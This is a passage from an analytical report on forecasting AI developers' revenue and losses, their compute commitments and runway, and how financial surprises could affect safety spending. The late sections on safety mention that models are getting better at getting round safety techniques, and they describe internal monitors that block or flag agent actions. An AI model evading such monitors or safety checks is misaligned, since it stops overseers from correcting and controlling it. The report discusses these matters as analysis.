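| Revenue above forecast, loss larger | 10% | 30% | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| Revenue above forecast, loss smaller | 40% | 20% | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Revenue below forecast, loss larger | 40% | 20% | −0.92 | −1.61 |
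| Revenue below forecast, loss smaller | 10% | 30% | −2.30 | −1.20 |

Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that revenue will beat its forecast and a 50% chance that the loss will be larger than forecast. If a website asked about revenue and loss in separate questions, they would always get identical scores. A question about both together shows who understood the company's spending better.

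Ben has no reason to copy Ann's figures if he believes his own. By his probabilities, his average score would be −1.37 for reporting his own figures and −1.75 for reporting hers.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact result, so a near miss gets no extra credit, which matters when forecasting amounts of money. Gneiting and Raftery propose the energy score, which measures distance. In its simplest form, it is the average distance between the forecaster's scenarios and the result, minus half the average distance between two scenarios drawn at random from the same forecast. Lower scores are better, and the subtraction keeps forecasters from being penalised too heavily for admitting uncertainty. If a forecaster gives only one scenario, the score is that scenario's distance from the result.

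Suppose Ann now gives equal chances to two scenarios, revenue of 130 with a loss of 10 and revenue of 100 with a loss of 50. Ben pairs the same numbers the other way, 130 with 50 and 100 with 10. Actual revenue turns out to be 130 and the loss 50. Ann's scenarios are 40 and 30 away from that outcome, for an average of 35. Ben's are 0 and 50 away, for an average of 25.

Two random draws from either person's forecast are the same scenario half the time and 50 apart the other half, so they are 25 apart on average. Subtracting half of that, 12.5, gives Ann a score of 22.5 and Ben a score of 12.5. Someone who gave a 25% chance to each of the four possible pairs would score 15. Compared with that forecast, Ben's score is 2.5 better because he got the connection between revenue and losses right, and Ann's is 7.5 worse because she got it wrong.

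Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a simple reference forecast such as this one with four equal chances. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting. For the Brier score, this gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but there are only a few AI companies to forecast, so it is safer to publish the raw scores.

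The energy score also gives too little weight to the smaller amount when the two differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 30 times its operating loss, so an ordinary error in revenue would outweigh a large relative error in the loss. Dividing each amount by its typical forecast error before measuring the distances would solve this, as long as everyone agrees on the divisors before the results come out.

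### What happens at ordinary companies?

*Revenue Surprises and Stock Returns* (Jegadeesh and Livnat, 2004) measured revenue and earnings surprises in 165,708 quarterly results of listed US companies from 1987 to 2003, excluding financial companies and utilities. It compared each company's revenue and earnings per share with the same quarter a year earlier, adjusted for the company's recent trend, and divided the difference by the usual variation in its growth.

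The correlation between revenue surprises and earnings surprises was 0.26. It was 0.29 for small companies and 0.18 for large ones.

Jegadeesh and Livnat also sorted the companies into fifths by revenue surprise and, separately, by earnings surprise. An average of 480 companies a quarter were in the top fifth for revenue. Of these, 159 (33%) were also in the top fifth for earnings, and 54 (11%) were in the bottom fifth. Each share would be about 20% if the two surprises were unrelated, so a strong revenue surprise made a strong earnings surprise more likely but didn't guarantee one.

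A correlation of 0.26 between revenue and earnings means a correlation of −0.26 between revenue and the loss. In the normal-distribution example, the correlation between revenue and the loss is −0.32 when revenue and costs have a correlation of +0.8, and −0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Ordinary companies therefore resemble the +0.8 case, if their revenue and costs are about equally uncertain. Many of them, like Amazon, spend less when they sell less, but AI developers with large compute commitments can't cut their spending as easily.

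The numbers don't apply directly to AI developers for two other reasons. Jegadeesh and Livnat measured departures from a company's own trend, whereas investors in AI developers compare results with the company's forecast. Their sample included only companies with at least three years of earlier quarterly results, which excludes most very young companies.

They found that a revenue surprise in one quarter helped predict the earnings surprise in the next, and that analysts took about five or six months to account for it fully. Scenarios that run over several quarters should therefore carry part of a good or bad quarter into the next. Drawing each quarter independently will make the total for the year look too certain.

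Share prices also give some idea of how investors react to mixed results. Over the four days around an announcement, shares of companies in the top fifth for revenue surprises but the bottom fifth for earnings surprises did 0.78% worse than those of similar companies. Shares of companies in the bottom fifth for revenue and the top fifth for earnings did 1.27% better. Investors in the period therefore cared more about profit than revenue.

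Later research gives sales more weight. *Explaining Firms' Earnings Announcement Stock Returns* (Hand, Laurion and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 34 kinds of surprise in earnings announcements helped explain share price movements. Thirteen reliably did, and the most important was the company's own sales forecast for the next quarter compared with what analysts expected. None of the surprises in costs mattered. But all 34 together explained only 7.7% of the variation in price movements.

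Kama (2009), in *On the Market Reaction to Revenue and Earnings Surprises*, found that share prices reacted more to revenue surprises, and less to earnings surprises, at companies that spend heavily on research. If investors treat AI developers the same way, a developer that beats its sales forecast could raise money despite a larger loss. It could then spend still more, which would strengthen the link between revenue and costs.

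Analysts forecast cash flow far less often than revenue even for ordinary companies, so the shortage of loss forecasts for AI developers is an extreme case of a common pattern. *Beyond the street EPS surprise* (Bilinski, 2024) reports that by 2018, a large database of analysts' forecasts had revenue forecasts for 97% of its companies and cash flow forecasts for 28%.

### Costs that rise faster than they fall

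Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, studied 7,629 companies from 1979 to 1998. They call these costs sticky because they rose by 0.55% on average when sales rose by 1%, but fell by only 0.35% when sales fell by 1%. Managers often keep staff and equipment through a downturn because they don't know whether it will last, and contracts take time to end.

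Costs are less sticky over longer periods. When Anderson and colleagues compared four-year periods instead of single years, costs rose by 0.74% for each 1% rise in sales and fell by 0.71% for each 1% drop. Costs were also less sticky when sales had already fallen the year before, and stickier at companies that needed more assets or employees for each dollar of sales.

Cost stickiness may be less general than the averages suggest. *Additional Evidence on the Sticky Behavior of Costs* (2016) notes that studies of large samples find sticky costs, while studies of single industries find little or no stickiness. *Cost Structure and Sticky Costs* argues that fixed costs distort the usual estimates, and that the results become unstable across parts of the sample after adjustment for those costs.

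These objections matter less for AI developers, because their contracts make their costs sticky. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether a manager chose to keep paying for a data centre or had no choice. But the 0.55% and 0.35% figures are poor estimates for a developer because they cover administrative and selling costs, which made up only about a fifth of OpenAI's operating costs in 2025. Most compute for paying customers and research appears in other lines.

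AI developers' costs can also respond much more strongly to growth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs rose by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in revenue. Neither company's annual sales have fallen yet, so nobody has measured how costs respond to a fall. Weiss, building on Anderson and colleagues' work, points out that when activity drops, earnings fall further at companies with stickier costs.

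In the worked example, a developer that rented compute at twice the usual cost and reinvested 90 cents of each extra dollar raised its costs by $1.40 per dollar of extra revenue. When sales fell, it saved only 25 cents per dollar of lost revenue. Its loss is therefore larger than forecast whether revenue is above or below forecast. If revenue has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the average loss is about 34, compared with 20 at the expected revenue. A forecaster who calculates the loss only at the expected revenue would report the smallest possible loss as the typical one.

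### Can people and AI systems make conditional forecasts?

AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at ordinary forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity in July 2026, meaning its test could not distinguish the AI systems' accuracy from that of skilled forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

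*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI systems had improved since but still trailed the best human forecasters, and they wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average person. A new test should give a better measure within a few months. Until then, there is no good evidence that an AI system's estimate of a developer's loss at a given revenue is as reliable as its estimate of the revenue.

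Prediction markets on conditional questions are rare, partly because they have to refund bets if the condition isn't met. A market on whether OpenAI will burn more than $40 billion in 2027 if its revenue exceeds $105 billion would hold traders' money for a year and might then return it. An AI system can answer the same question immediately, and several forecasting companies already sell this service.

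Alexander also distinguishes a conditional forecast from a causal one. If a popular new model increases both sales and spending on compute, a forecaster can correctly expect a larger loss when revenue is high. But raising sales in some other way, such as by advertising, wouldn't necessarily increase the loss. The conditional forecast is enough for a lender who only wants to know what to expect, but a manager deciding whether to cut prices needs the causal one.

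Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by adding more conditions, such as the quality of the latest model and the price of rented compute. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

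AI companies are particularly hard to forecast because both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous math problems) that year. A system that underestimates progress will probably underestimate revenue too, and a good conditional forecast of losses can't correct that.

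### Is there enough data to estimate a correlation?

Only a few companies build frontier models, and their record of paired forecasts covers three company-years. A correlation calculated from so few results is almost meaningless. If eight independent results gave a correlation of 0.26 between revenue surprises and cost surprises, the usual 95% range for the true value would run from about −0.54 to +0.82. In the earlier example, the chance of a loss above 70 would be roughly 17% at the low end of that range and 0.4% at the high end. Narrowing the range to about ±0.1 would take some 340 independent results, which two companies reporting every quarter would need about 42 years to produce, and the industry would have changed by then.

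The scoring rules have the same problem. In 2026 both companies beat their revenue forecasts, but only OpenAI's burn was larger than forecast. If Ann and Ben had applied their probabilities to both companies, Ann's total logarithmic score would be −3.22 and Ben's would be −2.81. The two results were therefore 1.5 times as likely under Ben's forecast as under Ann's, which is very weak evidence that Ben is the better forecaster.

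This is a good argument against publishing a single correlation as if someone had measured it. But without a published correlation, anyone who combines separate revenue and loss forecasts has to assume one. Many readers will treat the two as independent, which the accounting research suggests is wrong even for ordinary companies.

Scenarios depend less on past results because much of the connection between revenue and costs comes from contracts and prices that a forecaster can look up. The reinvestment rate remains uncertain, so the forecaster can publish results for several rates and let readers choose the one they find most plausible. In the worked example, revenue of 130 at the usual serving cost gives a profit of 2.5 if the reinvestment rate is 0, a loss of 12.5 if it is 0.5, and a loss of 27.5 if it is 1.

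## Can AI developers keep funding themselves when both forecasts miss?

A company's runway is how long it can operate before its money runs out. It equals the company's cash and unused credit divided by its cash burn. A company with $100 billion that burns $25 billion a year has a runway of four years.

How long an AI developer's cash lasts depends on both its revenue and its spending. If sales fall short of the forecast, it burns cash faster, because most of its costs don't fall with sales. Investors also tend to value a company less after bad news, so it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

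OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Its current funding round values it at $1.25 trillion. The table compares its December forecast for 2027 with two worse scenarios. The last two columns show how much of the company new investors would own if they covered the whole year's cash burn.

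| OpenAI in 2027, $ billion | Revenue | Spending | Burn | Runway | Share sold at $1.25 trillion | Share sold at half that valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December forecast | 105 | 145 | 40 | 3.3 years | 3% | 6% |
| Revenue only as high as forecast in February | 62 | 145 | 83 | 1.6 years | 7% | 13% |
| Same, with spending $25 billion over plan | 62 | 170 | 108 | 1.2 years | 9% | 17% |

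OpenAI's spending in 2026 exceeded its February plan by about $25 billion. The last row assumes the same error, which would cut the runway from more than three years to about 14 months.

Most of the $130 billion is probably cash, though it may include some other assets. OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $25 billion in cash and has since closed a $122 billion funding round, according to *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analyst's note (Rolfes, 2026). It had burned about $30 billion by the end of September.

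### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion in a 10 November filing, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The largest payments are due in the late 2020s.

| Period | Anthropic owes, $ billion | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
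| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at the end of September Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit, a total of $146.7 billion. Its November IPO grew from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion when the banks sold extra shares, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that. A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. Together these come to about $264 billion, or 3.7 times what Anthropic owes in the first twelve months.

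Most of the largest contracts are hard to leave. The table lists the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay three cloud companies, according to Sean's reading of the filing, and the most it could pay SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
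| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | First contract to May 2029 | 90 days' notice |

Spread evenly, the three cloud contracts cost about $34 billion a year. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

The SpaceX figure comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. SpaceX's own filing had described a smaller deal, at $1.25 billion a month. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus shows about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, and Anthropic can't give notice to end the deal before January 2027. There are two contracts, and Anthropic can't give notice on the other until March. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates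 that Anthropic could therefore be out of both by the end of May 2027.

At the full rate, the SpaceX contracts would cost about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Ending them would save Anthropic more than any other cut it could make quickly. But SpaceX can leave on the same notice, and its own AI models compete with Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could leave before the replacement capacity is ready.

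Cape Fear Advisors counts another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as conditional or open to termination. This helps the company little in the near term, because it expects to owe only $4.3 billion of that amount by September 2027. Some of the conditions also concern the supplier's financing, buildings or permits, so Anthropic can't use them to cancel.

### Could Anthropic pay if its sales stopped growing?

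Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave than Anthropic is. Customers had promised $10.8 billion of future revenue by June 2026, as Kahn reports, and $13.8 billion by September. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called its revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

So far customers have mostly spent more. By September 2026, those who had been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to figures in Rijo. But some had doubts. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far.

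Suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at October's rate of $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, and its costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter rate of about $22 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. It would then have about $250 billion left for compute over those four and a quarter years. Its $264 billion of cash, investments and credit would bring that to a little over $510 billion, enough to pay the $451.6 billion it owes in that time. By the same arithmetic, it could still pay if its revenue were 18% lower throughout, at about $66 billion a year.

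This margin may not exist. Sean notes that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which would cost an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic has to take them and pays evenly over the four years, it would be $35 billion to $50 billion short by the end of 2030. It would also have no money for compute it hasn't ordered yet and would have to repay the credit.

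Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic signed its Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts later, so his remark can't show how cautious those contracts are. Judging that would require the company's current forecasts, which the prospectus doesn't include.

### What OpenAI owes

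OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing capacity through 2030, according to Radar Digital. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), a brief Chinese report, gives the same sum through the end of 2029. The average bill from October 2026 would be about $176 billion a year if the commitment runs through 2030, and $231 billion if it ends in 2029. In June, Rolfes put OpenAI's total obligations at about $1.2 trillion across seven groups of suppliers, and noted that the published figures overlap. OpenAI has not published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of this it could cancel.

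If the $750 billion covers the same kinds of spending as the $856 billion in the July presentation, OpenAI has already signed contracts for most of its planned spending.

That plan also expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI has burned about $30 billion of that and holds about $130 billion, so it would still have to raise about $120 billion even if its revenue reached the planned $840 billion. If revenue were 10% lower, it could need up to $80 billion more, for a total of about $200 billion. OpenAI had raised $185.9 billion in total by June, according to Rolfes.

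Raising money has become harder. OpenAI cut the target for its current round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion by the end of October. That would cover less than three months of its recent burn. OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy families and individuals.

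*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Market sentiment had therefore already turned against OpenAI before the press reported its flat November sales. The round was still open in December, when Landymore described investors as hesitant.

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Forlini suggests that the rise in Anthropic's share price since it went public could help OpenAI's sale. But investors who want to own part of an AI developer can now choose Anthropic, which loses far less money.

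### What can a developer do after a bad surprise?

Some ways of saving cash take effect within weeks, but the largest depend on contracts or on other companies' consent.

**Stopping short-term rentals** is probably the quickest large saving for Anthropic, which spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Much of that probably went to SpaceX, so Anthropic would save the money only after the notice periods end.

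**Cutting research.** A developer can stop an experiment in a day, but it still owes rent on any chips it has committed to. It can offset that rent only if customers need the chips, which is unlikely after disappointing sales, or if another company rents them. Research staff are a smaller cost, which the developer can cut within months.

OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator. Closing a product that uses a lot of compute and earns little makes sense when chips are scarce, because it frees them for other products. When the developer has too many chips, closing such a product mostly saves money on staff and marketing.

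Developers can resell computing capacity they aren't using, as SpaceX did when it rented Anthropic the use of two data centres. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity. It found a customer because Anthropic was short of compute. If demand fell across the industry, many developers would be selling at once and the price would collapse, as it did for bandwidth after 2000.

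**Renegotiating contracts.** In April 2026 OpenAI persuaded Microsoft to cap its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue at a total of $38 billion through 2030. Rolfes estimates that Microsoft would otherwise have received $108 billion to $135 billion, so the cap would save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. The payments would reach the cap around 2028, so the new terms add little to OpenAI's cash before then. What Microsoft will receive after 2030 is not public.

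A developer can raise prices in weeks. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI's 55 million paying subscribers would each have to bring in about $80 a month to cover all the company's costs, including research. Each brought in $33 to $40 a month in early 2026. About 41% of subscribers already leave within a year, so prices that high would probably drive many more away. Anthropic's business customers can respond to higher prices by using its models less.

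**Borrowing and selling shares.** Drawing on agreed credit is fast, though lenders often attach conditions. Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute and expires thirty months after the flotation, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It will therefore expire by May 2029, in the middle of Anthropic's most expensive years. Selling shares takes months, and its success depends on the same news that made the money necessary. Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in November, when it did not urgently need the money, which protects it better than any of the cuts would.

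A company that needs cash within a quarter can draw on credit, raise prices and let rentals lapse, but none of these would cover a gap the size of OpenAI's.

### Is the spending sustainable?

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that a model such as GPT-5 can lose money and still be a sound investment, because the research behind it helps with later models. This is a good argument about value, but a company with excellent prospects still fails if it can't pay its bills before that value arrives.

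Another argument is that developers could stop investing and live off their existing models. Independent providers presumably don't lose money on cheap open-weight models, so developers that charge far more probably earn a good margin on each request. A single developer that stopped research would soon lose its customers to a rival with a better model. But if every developer lost funding, no rival would have a better model, and developers would keep their customers.

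Without research, Anthropic would have made about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. But its commitments leave it with $70.7 billion of compute to pay for over the next year. With revenue of $81 billion and other costs of $22 billion, it would lose about $12 billion even if it did no research. Serving customers would use only about $12 billion of the compute, at the cost per dollar of revenue it reported for the first half. To break even, Anthropic would have to resell about a fifth of the remaining $58 billion at the price it pays, or lay off research staff.

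The argument was weaker for OpenAI to begin with, because its costs other than research already used up all its revenue in 2025.

Sceptics such as Ed Zitron think the commitments can't be met, and Rolfes makes the most detailed case for this view about OpenAI. At OpenAI's adjusted gross margin of 33%, Rolfes finds no level of revenue in the base case at which the company stops burning cash. It would need a margin of about 54% with revenue of $30 billion, or 42% with revenue of $100 billion. A 42% margin is not absurd, since OpenAI aimed for more than that in 2025, but the company missed its target.

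Other parts of the case are flawed. Rolfes compares $80 billion of committed compute in 2028 with projected revenue of $62 billion, but that was OpenAI's forecast for 2027. Its forecast for 2028 was $100 billion. The note also gives OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2030 as $665 billion, several times the total of OpenAI's yearly cash burn forecasts, so the figure probably covers spending on compute. Rolfes saw no data to support $30 billion of revenue in 2026, but OpenAI now expects $35 billion.

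OpenAI's own July plan is better evidence for the sceptics, because compute would cost slightly more than the company earns even if revenue grew tenfold by 2030. OpenAI can meet its commitments only if sales grow roughly that fast and investors also provide more than $100 billion. If sales fall well short, investors will probably offer less just as OpenAI needs more. Anthropic could pay most of what it owes through 2030 even if its sales didn't grow. The case that the commitments can't be met is therefore much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, though OpenAI's contracts may be easier to leave than outsiders know.

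### What would happen to suppliers and lenders?

A developer's missed payment would hit its suppliers first. According to Sean, Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the $578 billion in future sales that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and one of its lenders, so if Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose future sales, the value of its stake and any money it had lent at the same time. Microsoft, which Anthropic owes at least $44.9 billion, took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale.

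The Bank of England warned about such links in November 2026. Reuters reported that the Bank's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

Lenders can also be exposed to a developer without lending to it. According to Augment, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt in June for a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would depend on Anthropic's lease payments. The debt had three layers, of $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, and the chip designer Broadcom had agreed to support the value of the chips behind the safer layers. As of June, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

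If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for 60% of the debt, or about $21 billion, repaying the layers in order would cover the safest $6 billion in full and about 61 cents on the dollar of the $25 billion layer, before Broadcom's support. The lenders behind the last $4.5 billion would lose everything, and Broadcom might have to pay up to $10 billion. The chips could easily sell for less, because Anthropic would be most likely to default when other developers were also giving up chips.

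Suppliers' funding problems can also hurt developers. Some of Anthropic's future capacity depends on suppliers raising money to build it, and they borrow against their contracts with developers. If lenders lost confidence in those contracts, the suppliers might not finish the data centres. Anthropic would then owe less but have less capacity to sell.

Shareholders already react to news about a single developer. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents AI data centres to customers including OpenAI, fell 12% on 4 December, the day the press reported OpenAI's flat sales. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, but its chief executive had testified at a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI's sales probably explain only part of that fall.

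## What happens to safety spending when both forecasts miss?

AI developers spend money on four kinds of safety work: alignment research to make models behave as intended, testing for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring of models in use, and security to protect models and company systems from theft and attack. A developer short of money or chips could cut any of these, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because companies almost never report them separately.

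OpenAI's accounts would normally record both a safety researcher's pay and the compute for a safety experiment as research and development. OpenAI also has no separate alignment division whose spending could be counted. After the leaders of its main alignment team quit in May 2024, it moved the remaining researchers into its general research arm, Holmes reported at the time in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The size of a safety budget also depends on who decides what counts as safety work, because some work, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, makes the model both safer and a better product.

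### What the companies have disclosed

The best figure for safety spending is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research by AI agents took about 12%. Anthropic published both figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute.

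Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, and its serving costs suggest that research took between $6.5 billion and $7.5 billion of that. If safety's 6% share of research compute in July held all quarter, safety work used about $0.4 billion of compute, or between 2% and 3% of revenue. That excludes staff, who may cost more than the compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort.

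Anthropic also described how it monitors AI agents inside the company. In August, a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or at least 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50. People therefore do very little of this monitoring, and most of its cost is probably compute.

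OpenAI has published no comparable share. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company said in August 2026 that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it will not bill customers for this. The total depends on how much work the system covers. If it covered a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI will spend on compute in 2026, it would cost about $1 billion a year.

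Staff counts are even scarcer. OpenAI's alignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in 2024, and neither company seems to have published a count of its safety staff since.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give a safety budget, but it describes how the work is changing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. Spending the same share of compute on safety could therefore achieve less each year. If models take over more of the research, safety work will also need fewer people and more chips, which would make it more vulnerable to a chip shortage.

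Outsiders can't check any of these figures yet. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its purpose, and publish the totals. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Even an error that size may be too large for tracking safety work, which was only 6% of research compute at Anthropic.

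### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous people familiar with the safety team that was promised this share. They said the team received far less, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later investigation by *The New Yorker*, summarised by Tech Brew, found that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

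Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. *The New Yorker*'s figure would fit the last reading, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year, when that reading could have been tested.

The wording was also weak because it promised a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's compute was growing quickly. If it grew faster than expected, the promised amount would be a smaller share of the total than planned. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, used 100 units in the first year, and tripled its use every year after that. A steady 5 units a year would be 5% of its compute in the first year and 0.2% in the fourth. Even 20 units a year would be only 0.7% in the fourth year.

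Weak sales can't explain the refusals. OpenAI's run-rate doubled in the six months to February 2024, while the team was asking for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Internal politics probably mattered too. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

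Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. That October, Fortune reported staff complaints that OpenAI had released its o1 model too early. These reports show strain over priorities at a company with fast-growing sales and large losses, but they don't show that a missed forecast caused it.

### What each combination of surprises predicts

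The predictions below are inferences from how developers buy compute, since no company has published its safety spending for long enough to test them.

When revenue is higher than forecast and the loss is smaller, a developer has plenty of money for safety but may not have enough chips. In Dario Amodei's example, a company spends $100 billion on compute regardless of demand. The table uses a 6% share of research compute for safety work.

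| Demand, $ billion | Compute for research | Safety's 6% share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below forecast | 70 | 4.2 | loss of 10 |
| As forecast | 50 | 3.0 | profit of 50 |
| Above forecast | 30 | 1.8 | profit of 110 |

Safety compute falls by 40% in the company's most profitable year. Anthropic seems to have avoided this in 2026, because it rented extra chips and research's share of its compute appears to have grown. But a company that can't find chips to rent would have to choose between customers, training and safety research. That choice could become more common, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

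In 2026, OpenAI's revenue and cash burn were both higher than it forecast in February. A company in this position is buying more chips than it planned, so its safety teams can get more compute even if their share falls. But it also depends on investors, who may want to see a new model before they fund the next round, and that could shorten testing.

If a data centre opens late, revenue and the loss can both come in below forecast. The developer has saved money on rent but can't quickly use it to get other chips, and customers are already waiting for compute. Safety experiments would probably be among the first to lose compute. Safety staff would be fairly secure, because the developer isn't short of money.

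If revenue is lower and the loss larger than forecast, the developer still owes rent on chips that its customers aren't using, so running safety experiments on them costs almost nothing extra. But the developer is under pressure to cut what it still can, including staff, outside contractors and the time between finishing a model and selling it, so safety researchers might have more compute and fewer colleagues.

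Cutting those researchers would save little. If a company employed 500 at $1 million each, they would cost $0.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic has to pay for compute over the next twelve months. Saving that amount would barely change OpenAI's quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. Savings on safety would be more noticeable at Anthropic, whose third-quarter operating loss was not much more than the estimated cost of its safety compute that quarter.

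Pressure on release dates may matter more for safety than budgets do. According to Parekh, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. Some were asking whether the companies should train new ones at all. Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its revenue, so holding one back would always be expensive, and it would be hardest for a company whose sales were already below forecast. OpenAI's sales have been flat for only about two months, which is too short a time to show whether weak sales will make it less willing to delay a release.

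### Which safety work protects revenue?

Some safety work pays for itself. Business customers won't hand their data to a company that can't protect it, and a serious attack carried out with a developer's model could bring lawsuits and new rules. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A company under financial pressure therefore has good reasons to keep paying for security and for filters that stop people using its models to write malware.

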